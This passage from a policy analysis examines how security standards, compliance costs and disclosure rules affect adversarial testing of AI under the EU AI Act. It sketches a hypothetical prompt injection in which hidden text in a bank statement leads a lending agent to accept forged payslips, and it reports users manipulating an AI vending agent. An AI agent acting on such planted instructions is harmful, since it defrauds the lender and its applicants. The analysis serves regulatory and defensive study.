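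Every module named on either list is there for FIPS 140-3. From April 2022, NIST accepted reports under the older FIPS 140-2 only if they left a certificate's expiry date unchanged. It planned to move the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after 21 September 2026, which would end their use in new systems. The government approved FIPS 140-3 in 2019, so the change of standard has taken about seven years.

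Officials have also changed the rule that discouraged patching. FedRAMP (2025) says it generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with known vulnerabilities. It also tries to avoid giving providers a reason to leave data unencrypted, which can be simpler than using a non-compliant module. Within months, the maker of the popular cryptographic library Bouncy Castle (2025) began issuing patches for its validated modules between certifications.

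The current rules, FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), accept patched descendants of a validated module, but a clarification in October excludes any new algorithm that a patch adds. As a result, repairs can now be adopted quickly, but new defences still have to wait for validation. Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026) reports that the vendor SafeLogic submitted a module with post-quantum algorithms in May 2026. The module was still in the comment stage in late November, more than two years after NIST approved its first post-quantum standards.

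### Standards used as checklists

Security rules can also require the wrong thing. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined what could go wrong in an organisation that complied perfectly. Six researchers read three US standards line by line, with at least three people on each, and recorded every rule that could leave a compliant organisation insecure. They found 148 problems:

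- 81 in the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, which contain 309 controls
- 46 in the payment-card industry's standard, which has 851
- 21 in one standard for electricity grids, which has 79

Some of the rules made security worse. The tax rules required regular password changes, which encourage people to write passwords down. Two sections of the card standard required auditors to do extra checks only where a company had installed certain protections, so companies without them had fewer ways to fail.

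Four compliance experts assessed 49 of the problems, chosen mainly from the most serious. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. The confirmed problems included 35 of the 40 in the tax and card rules but one of the nine in the grid standard, whose assessor had helped write the grid rules. The researchers read the rules more literally than the rules' writers probably intended, but all four experts had seen auditors treat such documents as checklists. The study shows how compliant organisations can be exposed, but it does not measure how many suffered breaches as a result.

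Stevens and colleagues found no clear channel for reporting a flaw in a standard. They contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. They reached the card industry's council through a member organisation, and the council changed one rule in the next version of its standard. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Above and Beyond* how organisations often try to fill the gaps themselves.

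Even a sound rule depends on how well compliance is checked. Most online shops prove that they meet the card standard with a questionnaire and a quarterly scan by a commercial service. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a fake shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They had it scanned by six services, four of them approved by the industry's council. For each service, they fixed only the flaws it required them to fix and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

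| Scanning service | Price | Approved | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (shared technology) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still sent login details without encryption. Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler set of checks on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

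They did not investigate why the scans were so lenient, but an obvious explanation is that the shop chooses and pays the scanner, and a stricter one costs it more in repairs. A lender hiring a firm to test its chat assistant for a compliance file would have the same incentive to choose a lenient tester. The results also suggest that approving testers helps only a little unless someone keeps checking their work. Scanner 3, the weakest, was not approved, but an approved service left 18 flaws in place.

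### Article 15 and AI agents

The AI Act's list of attacks is already becoming outdated. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that it assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and uses outside tools. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Users could easily manipulate its decisions without tampering with its training.

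Suppose the lender turns its language model into an agent that keeps notes between applications. A hidden instruction in a bank statement makes it record an employer as verified, and a month later it accepts forged payslips from that employer. This resembles data poisoning, but in Article 15 that term refers to training data, which the attacker has not touched. The bank statement would probably count as an adversarial example, though a test of single inputs could easily miss harm that appears a month later.

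The law could still cover such cases, because Article 15's general duty of resilience extends beyond the attacks it lists. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness is the closest of the Act's performance measures to what matters for agents, but that it is hard to achieve in practice. They also note that the Act contains little on malicious misuse, unlike the Code of Practice, and that many agents will not count as high-risk.

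Casarosa's earlier paper, *The risk of unreliable standards* (2024), went further and argued that Article 15 covers only the training stage. That is too strong, since the article also names adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which target finished systems. Her point about updating is more convincing. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if no suitable standard exists, and Casarosa found no timetable for revising them. She also objected that the Commission only has to consult an advisory forum before deciding their content alone.

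The ageing will matter most in the harmonised standard that providers will probably follow, because its draft has little on generative models. Gaps will probably take longer than usual to close, because the fast track that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025 lets the standards bodies skip the final vote and leave enquiry comments for the next version. Under the fast track, a small group of experts already working on the standards finishes six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry.

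A researcher could therefore correctly tell the enquiry that the cybersecurity draft missed attacks on an agent's notes, and the first version could still be published unchanged. Once the Commission accepted that version, providers could rely on it despite the known gap. NIST would have had to handle Rainbow the same way if it had approved the scheme before reading Beullens's paper.

CEN-CENELEC calls the fast-track measure exceptional and temporary, and says that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication. Speed matters because providers without a standard have to interpret vague legal duties alone. Resolving every objection first might have taken years, and a process as slow as the post-quantum competition would produce an AI standard that was already obsolete when published. The fast track's weakness is that CEN-CENELEC's announcement sets no deadline for the revised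 version.

### How far cryptography is a fair comparison

In the cases that went well, outsiders could attack a proposal before anyone had to use it, and NIST could easily reject it. Where a certificate covered only a particular version of a product, or an auditor worked from an old checklist, acting on a newly found flaw became expensive or optional. Both groups included standards with legal force, so legal force cannot explain the difference.

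It is more doubtful that an AI regulator could copy the competitions. Cryptographers have a clear definition of a broken cipher, which is one where someone can recover the key or read the message with less work than the designers claimed. They can also make attacks much harder by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, and at the speed of the 1998 machine, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years. Machine learning defences have no equivalent of key length. Even the most robust model that Google DeepMind's researchers tested failed more often when their attacking agents had more tries.

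A competition also needs entries that withstand attack if it is to produce a standard. Enough post-quantum candidates did so for NIST to choose several, whereas adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences for language models. A contest for jailbreak defences might therefore end with no winner, though the published attacks would still be valuable. A winning defence would also be less useful than a standard cipher, which every bank can use, because a defence that works on one model may fail on another or make it refuse too many honest customers.

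The experience with FIPS 140 applies more easily to AI, as a warning. Developers change AI models often, so an approval tied to one version would soon penalise them for making improvements. FedRAMP could relax its rule because a patch can usually fix a module without changing its cryptographic functions. Retraining a model to resist a new jailbreak may change its behaviour on every input, so a regulator could not easily treat it as a minor patch. Separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs are easier to update on their own, and letting developers improve them without repeating the full assessment would avoid some of the delay.

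## How compliance work takes specialists away from research

Repeated security assessments take up the time of the few people who understand attacks. If the lender's only specialist spends March writing up test results for the compliance file, nobody is building a better detector for hidden text that month. Crowding out is the loss of research when staff, money or attention go to compliance work instead. Staff matter most because a company can raise a budget within months, but a new specialist takes years to train.

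### The arithmetic of staff time

A simple formula, made up for illustration and not taken from any study, shows what the outcome depends on:

research time after the rule = research time before + specialists newly hired − (1 − s) × compliance time

All the times are in person-years per year, and s is the share of compliance work that also yields new knowledge.

Suppose a company's specialists do 10 person-years of research a year. A new rule requires 4 person-years of compliance work, and the company hires 2 more specialists. If a quarter of the compliance work yields new knowledge, research falls to 10 + 2 − 0.75 × 4 = 9 person-years. If half of it does, research stays at 10, and if three quarters does, research rises to 11.

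The value of s depends on whether the rule requires routine testing or new methods, such as an adaptive attack on a new defence. Copying a result into a second regulator's template adds nothing.

A new hire adds to the field only if they come from outside it. If one of the two specialists left a university post where they did research full time, the field has gained only one person. Total research is then 8 person-years in the bad case and 10 in the good one, so the good case leaves the total unchanged.

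### Hours spent on compliance

The most quoted figures on compliance time come from ordinary cybersecurity. In 2023 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked for comments on overlapping security rules and received 86 responses, many from trade associations. According to its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), a financial industry council said that many of its sector's chief information security officers spent between 30% and more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. Many respondents also said that compliance spending took resources from their security programmes. OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity regulation harmonization need to be done correctly not quickly*, a trade press article, attributes a similar figure of 30–40% to an official at the US Government Accountability Office.

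These figures are weak evidence about research. Industry bodies have an interest in making rules look expensive, and ONCD notes that the summary does not represent its own views. Dealing with regulators is part of a chief security officer's job as a manager, so the specialists below may spend much less time on it. The respondents mainly complained about duplication. The Aerospace Industries Association, for example, supported a minimum level of security for everyone and asked for fewer repeated audits. Duplicated compliance work is the most certain to take time away from research, since nobody learns anything by answering the same question twice.

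AI rules can overlap in the same way. *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a common framework for Canada's AI rules, collected data from 15 organisations in the public and private sectors. An organisation that deals with four jurisdictions separately spends 192 to 256 person-hours on an AI system of medium complexity, and then 40 to 60 hours a year keeping the paperwork current. Between 60% and 70% of the documentation overlaps. At about 1,700 working hours a year, the 4 person-years in the example would cover the initial work on 27 to 35 such systems. The figures call for some caution because a heavy burden strengthens the paper's case for its framework. They also do not separate security testing from other assessment.

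Reported compliance hours in Europe are still low. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners, most of them in large organisations and 73% of them on projects that the AI Act affects. Almost half (47%) spent less than 10 hours a month working out legal obligations and checking that they met them. Those who made forecasts expected a marked increase, in some cases of 50%. For someone spending 10 hours a month, a 50% increase would bring the total to 180 hours a year, or about a tenth of their working time.

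That would barely affect a research team. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun when Lai and colleagues ran the survey in early 2026, and companies were doing much of the work on a best-effort basis. One respondent's main challenge was finding capacity for the Act while meeting daily delivery pressures. The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' own networks, and consisted mostly of people who specify, manage or build systems rather than attack them.

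Neither study measured how much research the compliance work displaced. Measuring this would require time records from a company's attack specialists before and after a rule took effect, ideally with records from a similar team that the rule did not cover. Frontier developers would be the best place to look, since Article 55 already applies to them and they employ many of the people who could do the research. Without such records, an estimate of displacement at these companies is a guess.

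Academics could lose time too, although the AI Act exempts research. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that researchers who suspect their work involves a high-risk system must first find out whether the Act's obligations apply. If so, they need a risk management system, which they must maintain after publication. This might affect someone who releases working code for a credit-scoring model hardened against attacks. University groups seldom have compliance staff, so the researchers would have to do this work in time they would otherwise spend on research. The paper makes a legal argument and does not count how many researchers have changed their plans.

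### The dispute over the AI Act's cost

Estimates in euros differ far more than estimates in hours. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) restates the official figures from 2021. A provider of a high-risk system that follows standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000, and some providers would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost for a small or medium-sized company at up to €400,000 in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*.

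Most of the gap comes from the quality management system, the set of procedures and records that Article 17 requires. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the think tank that had led the cost study for the Commission, estimates that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspects that Mueller added the two highest numbers. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. Each side is right about some companies, since a bank or a maker of medical devices will already have a quality system, while a start-up with eight employees probably won't.

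The €31 billion total is harder to defend. According to CEPS, Mueller probably reached it by applying a 17% overhead to all investment in AI. The Commission's study had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. It had also applied the full 17% only to companies that did none of the required work already, and careful developers test for accuracy anyway. The Commission itself estimated the total at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

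*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both still repeat the higher, disputed figures of €400,000 and 17%, without saying that the €400,000 figure assumes a company with no quality system. The Commission said in late 2025 that no reliable calculations of the Act's cost existed, because most of it did not yet apply.

At €40 an hour, the labour cost the Commission uses for information services, €10,000 pays for 250 hours of work, close to the Canadian figure, and €400,000 pays for 10,000 hours, or about six person-years. Both estimates overstate the hours, because attack specialists cost more than €40 an hour and part of the money goes to consultants and software.

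The effect on research depends more on who works these hours. Quality managers and lawyers do most of the work on a quality system, so even a very expensive one might take little time from people who study attacks. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article from the industry side, cites an estimate by the German AI Association of €300,000 a year, of which about €100,000 is for personnel and the rest for certification. The lender needs no outside certifier, so its costs would probably be lower and consist mostly of staff time.

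High compliance costs can also lead to work that helps neither security nor research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that expensive requirements and heavy fines encourage companies to follow the letter of the EU AI Act while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. For example, an engineer might spend a month redesigning a product just so that it falls outside the high-risk category.

### Mandated security spending in hospitals

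American hospitals offer a longer record of legal pressure on security. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security tools that hospitals bought before a breach, such as encryption and intrusion detection, with tools they bought in response to one. The sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* The researchers used a hazard model to estimate how each factor changed the rate of breaches, controlling for characteristics such as hospital size and academic status.

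In one version of the analysis, which measures investment in money, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower where no security law applied, but less than 1% lower where one did. Reactive spending made no detectable difference with or without a law. Kwon and Johnson attribute the gap to learning. A hospital that invests voluntarily has to work out which threats it faces, whereas one under a mandate may simply buy what the mandate requires.

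The same table also has a result that favours the laws. For a hospital with no security spending, the estimated breach rate under a law was about a fifth of the rate without one, though this advantage shrank as spending rose. The laws were therefore associated with a smaller return on extra spending. Learning may not be the reason, because once a law has brought a hospital up to a basic standard, the next purchase may have less left to prevent. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors around half the size of the effects, and the laws were not randomly assigned to hospitals.

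Two further studies by the same pair are consistent with this. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance did not affect actual security in those with mature operations. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared hospitals that formally declared that they met a federal standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that did not. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) add that some hospitals adopt security practices largely as a symbol, which influences how much they gain from them.

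None of these studies counted research, since hospitals do little security research. For AI, they imply that people who work to a mandate may learn less per hour than people who follow their own analysis of the threat, which would mean a low s. The effect should be strongest in organisations that already do the work well, such as frontier developers. For a company like the lender, which has done little so far, the gains that mandates bring to the least prepared organisations may matter more.

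### Labour rules and patents in France

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses French labour law to estimate how regulation in general affects innovation. Once a French company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and take on other duties. The share of companies that file patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies usually patented more when their export markets grew, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

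Aghion and colleagues estimated from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to incremental patents. Companies near the threshold filed as many highly cited or unusually novel patents as one would otherwise expect, perhaps because only a breakthrough is worth the extra rules. Allowing for this difference reduced the estimated loss of innovation only slightly, to 5.3%.

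This is an imperfect guide to robustness requirements. A works council produces no knowledge about attacks, so s is zero, whereas some testing under the AI Act does produce such knowledge. The labour rules also don't create a market for new inventions, as a security requirement can when companies underinvest in defence. The French companies held back because they wanted to stay small, not because compliance work took up their engineers' time. Aghion and colleagues also point out that they did not count the benefits of the rules, such as greater trust between employees and managers.

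The comparison is closer for laws with their own thresholds, such as the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. A developer just below either threshold has a reason to stay there, but few are close enough for this to change the total amount of research.

### Hiring, tools and relief

Supporters of obligations reply that if thousands of companies need evidence that their systems withstand attack, more students will learn to attack systems and more testing firms will open. This is plausible over a decade, but much less so over the two or three years in which companies first have to comply. In the Commission's consultations, EU governments said that skills in AI oversight were already scarce and that they were competing with the private sector for people who had them. The UK's AI Security Institute pays far less than AI companies do. A regulator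 that can't hire enough specialists may also be unable to tell a good test from a poor one, and companies would then have less reason to do the kind of testing that yields new knowledge.

Better tools would reduce the time spent on compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance work, because AI systems are growing faster than human experts can check them. Talluri's toolkit, which links attack results to articles of the AI Act, is an early example. Many of the practitioners whom Lai and colleagues surveyed were willing to try AI agents for compliance work, and hoped to cut the time needed to reach basic compliance by at least 10–30%.

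A saving of 30% could reverse the bad case in the example. Of the 4 person-years of compliance, 1 yields new knowledge and 3 do not. If tools remove 1.2 person-years, all of it routine work, the loss falls to 1.8 and research rises from 9 person-years to 10.2. A saving of 10% would raise it to only 9.4. These percentages are hopes, and no company in the survey was yet collecting its evidence automatically. Most respondents also wanted a human to approve the agents' work, which limits the saving.

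The Act itself gives small companies some relief, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists the main measures. Small and medium-sized companies get dedicated channels for questions and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop systems under an authority's supervision. Companies with fewer than 10 employees and a turnover below €2 million can use a simplified quality management system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending that simplification to all small and medium-sized companies and estimated that this would help about 7,000 more AI developers. It also proposed shorter documentation for somewhat larger companies, which would save each about €2,000 per system.

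This relief is well designed for research because it cuts paperwork but keeps the duty to withstand attack. It does little for a small company whose only machine-learning engineer must do the security testing on top of everything else. Such a company will probably pay another firm to run the tests, and whether anyone learns from them will depend on that firm.

### What the delay changes

The European Commission has itself used the crowding-out argument. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) presents the Commission's digital reforms as a way for companies to spend less time on compliance and more on innovating, with savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. Those savings are for the whole package, including changes to data and privacy law, so only part of them concerns AI.

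For high-risk systems, the main change was the postponement. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on these systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only bought more time. The law firm Kennedys likewise noted in its briefing on the original proposal, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, that the proposal did not change the substantive obligations for high-risk systems. If the only effect is delay, the 4 person-years of compliance work in the example will come later but will not be reduced.

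The delay could still reduce the work if the harmonised standards, including the one for cybersecurity, are ready before the new deadline. The Commission estimated that complying without them would cost 34% more, based on a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Without the standards, compliance in the example would take about 5.4 person-years instead of 4, and research in the bad case would fall to 8 instead of 9. The 34% is rough because two fifths of the companies gave no estimate and were counted as expecting no increase. The average among those that answered was about 57%.

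Some companies may avoid the work altogether. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reports that Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, worries that companies will rush risky systems to market before the deadline to save the cost of compliance. Systems released by then and meant for public authorities must comply from the end of 2030, but others can stay outside the Act until someone significantly changes them. A lender that took this route would lose no specialist time to the Act, but the Act would also give it no legal reason to hire another specialist.

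## How a duty to report flaws affects the search for them

Testing takes specialists' time, and a duty to report flaws gives a company another reason to avoid it, since a company that never looks has nothing to report. If a lender learns that white text on a bank statement can steer its document reader, it may have to tell an authority, and anyone who later sues can ask why it did not act sooner.

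### The economics of not looking

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the paradoxical conclusion that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding bad results, so sellers test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer only that a silent seller has not tested, so they have no reason to assume the worst.

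Suppose a firm sells fraud detectors to lenders. A detector known to be sound sells for 100, one known to be flawed sells for 0, and 30% are flawed. Nobody knows which, so an untested detector sells for 70. If the firm must disclose its results, a tested detector sells for 100 when sound and 0 when flawed, which also averages 70. The firm would pay for the test and gain nothing, so it does not test.

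The answer changes if the firm can repair a flaw for 40. It then sells the repaired detector for 100 and keeps 60, so testing brings in

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88

This is 18 more than selling untested, so testing is profitable whenever it costs less than 18. If flaws harm only buyers, 18 is also the most society should spend on testing, because a repair adds 60 of value and is needed 30% of the time. So a duty to disclose need not suppress useful testing. Shavell (1994) concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, and that letting them choose whether to disclose leads to too much investigation.

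A disclosure rule that leads to too much testing can still be the better choice. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that firms learn more about their products when they may withhold bad news, and that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their model, testing costs some firms more than others, so a firm that finds a flaw and stays silent can be mistaken for one that never tested.

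Suppose there are 100 firms and half can afford to test. If nobody can repair flaws, 35 of the 50 testers announce that their products are sound and 15 say nothing. Of the 65 silent firms, 35 have sound products, so buyers pay about 54 for a silent firm's product. A firm that tests expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 54 ≈ 86, so the test is worth about 32 more than the 54 it would get without testing.

| Rule in the example | Price of an untested product | Value of testing to the firm |
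|---|---|---|
| Must disclose, cannot repair | 70 | 0 |
| May stay silent, cannot repair | 54 | 32 |
| Must disclose, can repair for 40 | 70 | 18 |
| May stay silent, can repair for 40 | 60 | 28 |

In the last row, firms repair some of the flaws they find and hide the rest. The price of a silent firm's product settles at 60, where hiding a flaw is exactly as profitable as repairing it, and more than half of the flaws that firms find go unrepaired. Firms test more when they are free to keep quiet, but they repair less.

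These results assume that buyers know how common flaws are, that an authority has some chance of discovering whether a firm tested, and that only buyers suffer from a flaw. Flaws in AI often harm other people too. If each flawed detector also did 200 of harm to people whose identities fraudsters steal, finding and repairing flaws would be worth 0.3 × (60 + 200) = 78 per product to society, but the firm would still pay at most 18 for a test.

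The example also assumes that the firm knows no more than its buyers before it tests. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops that assumption, using the case of a homeowner who suspects water under the foundations. Suppose the detector firm's engineers privately put the chance of a flaw at 60%, while buyers still assume 30%. Testing now brings in 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, only 6 more than the firm would get by selling untested, although the test is worth 36 to society. If the engineers put the chance above 75%, the firm earns less by testing than by selling untested, even if the test is free. A firm that is confident in its product instead tests too much, to distinguish itself from the others.

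This version is probably closer to AI developers' position. Anyone who builds an agent on a language model knows that attackers have broken most published defences, and so can suspect a weakness without testing for it. Bar-Gill and Porat also analyse a compromise in which sellers must disclose what they know, but only after the sale. This rule encourages more investigation than a duty to disclose before the sale, but less than a right to silence. It can be the best of the three rules when flaws can be repaired.

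Liability can remove the disincentive to look for flaws that a reporting duty creates. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, disclosure rules make no difference if a company must compensate buyers for all harm, however careful it was. Buyers no longer need the information, and the company wants it because flaws will cost it money. Under negligence, where a company pays only if it took too little care, the disincentive remains.

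### When the law requires a test but not a thorough one

A government could order companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could control testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure. But regulators seldom know enough to specify every test that matters. US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

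Suppose the detector firm must test but may choose how. A thorough test costs 12 and finds every flaw, and a shallow one costs 1 and finds one flaw in ten. The firm must repair every flaw it finds, so the total cost per product is 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 24 with the thorough test and 1 + 0.03 × 40 = 2.20 with the shallow one. If buyers can't tell which test the firm used, the product sells for the same price either way, and the firm picks the shallow test. Buyers eventually realise this and pay 73, because 73 of every 100 products are now sound. The firm keeps 70.80 per product, hardly more than it earned without any test.

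If buyers could see which test the firm had run, the thorough one would bring in 100 − 24 = 76, and the firm would choose it without being told to. Disclosing how thoroughly a firm tested can therefore matter as much as requiring a test, but only when customers care about the flaw. It may not work for a flaw that leaks loan applicants' payslips, because the lender buys the software, not the applicants.

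Sellers may not offer that detail voluntarily. *Test Design*, a theoretical economics paper, finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that raising the standard for a pass would make the market more efficient. Under the AI Act, most high-risk providers choose their own attacks and thresholds, so they face the same choice as the detector firm. That choice is more harmful when shallow tests are weak against adaptive attackers, because passing a shallow test looks much like passing a rigorous one.

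### Breach reports that nobody writes

The best evidence on how companies treat damaging findings comes from American cybersecurity. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. Both can cover a technical consultant's work if the consultant is helping a lawyer.

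*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how these rules change what companies do after a breach, using 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes conducted between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper for security researchers, lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 breach investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and 5 others. The interviewers found many of them through the lists of approved firms that cyber insurers publish. They asked the participants to check a summary of the findings about lawyers.

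The second stage of the study included interviews with 23 lawyers who manage responses to breaches. None encouraged a final written report in every case, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

Many lawyers blamed the decline in written reports on recent court decisions, especially a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on its breach. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before that ruling and at most 25% did afterward. These accounts are recollections, and no one has counted the reports.

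When investigators did write reports, lawyers often edited them. One investigator described two or three days of argument over whether to write that a server was vulnerable. Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if investigators list nine improvements and the client makes three, a later victim can point to the other six. Some lawyers therefore passed on recommendations orally or summarised them in a memo of their own. Investigators complained that technical details suffered, and that security teams without written recommendations found it harder to get money from management.

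The practice also distorts the record. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when a breach occurred despite good security, and less willing when the company's security was very poor. The failures people could learn the most from are therefore the least likely to be documented, even inside the company. Outsiders learn even less. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest US cyber insurers sees a technical report in fewer than 5% of claims, and a regulator told them that it now asked for reports only half-heartedly.

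Breach investigations start after the damage, however, while the disclosure model is about looking for flaws beforehand. The closest equivalent in the interviews is the penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. Because companies run these tests in the ordinary course of business, courts seldom treat them as privileged. A court refused to let the insurer Premera Blue Cross withhold security audits done in the two years before its 2015 breach, even though lawyers had supervised them.

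Lawyers responded by softening the documents. Several removed alarming language or colour-coded warnings, and one told testers to leave a penetration test report in draft because the results were terrible. But most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits seldom stopped companies from testing. They called that danger "more theoretical rather than real", since the benefit of preventing a breach far outweighed the risk that a document would surface in court. A few lawyers disagreed and said some clients might avoid thorough testing.

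The interviews are therefore good evidence that legal risk suppresses records, but weaker evidence that it suppresses testing. They may understate the effect on testing, because the outside lawyers and investigators interviewed mostly meet companies that have already decided to hire someone. Schwarcz and colleagues also left out companies' own general counsels, who might know about tests that never took place. Some alarming reports were sales pitches for the tester's other services, so deleting a warning was not always a loss. The findings also depend on American discovery rules, which give opponents much more power to demand documents than courts in most of Europe do.

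In adversarial machine learning, failing to record a flaw does much of the same harm as failing to test for it. If a contractor describes a trick only to one lender's lawyers, other lenders cannot learn from it, and after a few staff changes that lender may forget why it patched its detector.

### Advice on red-team results

Lawyers now give similar advice about AI. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge that companies have a reason not to document red teaming thoroughly, because the documents could show that the company knew of a flaw. When they wrote, President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force and no court had ruled on whether privilege covers such tests.

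One recommendation is to separate legal testing from business testing, with a different team for each. Under this approach, outside lawyers hire the testers for the legal track, the contract says that the purpose is legal advice, and only staff who need the results see them. The approach is based on a case about the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach and kept the lawyers' investigation privileged. Even with privilege, an opponent can still question employees about the facts that a test revealed.

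Giving a regulator even a summary of privileged findings can end the privilege for those findings. Eichen and colleagues therefore say it is safest to give regulators and the public little or nothing from privileged testing. The AI Act requires high-risk providers to keep signed test reports, so a European lender could not follow this advice for its mandatory tests. It could, however, put ordinary tests in the compliance file and send the most searching ones to its lawyers, so that an authority would see only the less informative tests.

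By 2026 the advice had become more balanced. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026) reports on a panel at the RSAC security conference, where speakers told companies to involve lawyers before testing begins. They said that copying a lawyer into emails afterwards would not create legal privilege, and that a finding the company had chosen not to fix could become a "smoking gun". Courts still disagree about when privilege applies. According to The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, most require legal advice to be the main purpose of a communication, but a minority require only that it be a significant one.

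The same panel gave companies a strong reason to look for flaws. Scott Giordano, a lawyer, said that red teaming was "rapidly becoming a legal standard", and another lawyer, David Patariu, warned that a company unable to prove it had tested would appear to have an inadequate security programme. If they are right, not testing carries a legal risk. In the example, a firm that expected to lose 10 in court for not testing would pay up to 28 for a test instead of 18. The prediction comes from people who sell security and legal services, but it fits the ordinary idea of negligence, which compares a company's conduct with what a careful company would have done.

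### Laws that reward finding a flaw

Fines can discourage testing when a company has to report its own violations. Suppose that every flaw in the detector example also breaks the law and costs the firm a fine of 40 if an authority learns of it. The authority finds a quarter of the flaws by itself, so a firm that does not test expects to pay 0.3 × 0.25 × 40 = 3 in fines. A firm that tests and reports everything expects to pay 0.3 × 40 = 12. The extra 9 in expected fines cuts its gain from testing from 18 to 9.

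Lawmakers can reverse this by waiving the fine for flaws that a company finds and fixes itself. Testing then saves the company the expected fine of 3, which raises the value of testing to 21. Such a waiver is usually an affirmative defence, a set of facts that an accused company can prove to escape liability.

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, including adversarial testing and red teaming. The state's attorney general, who alone enforces the act, must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

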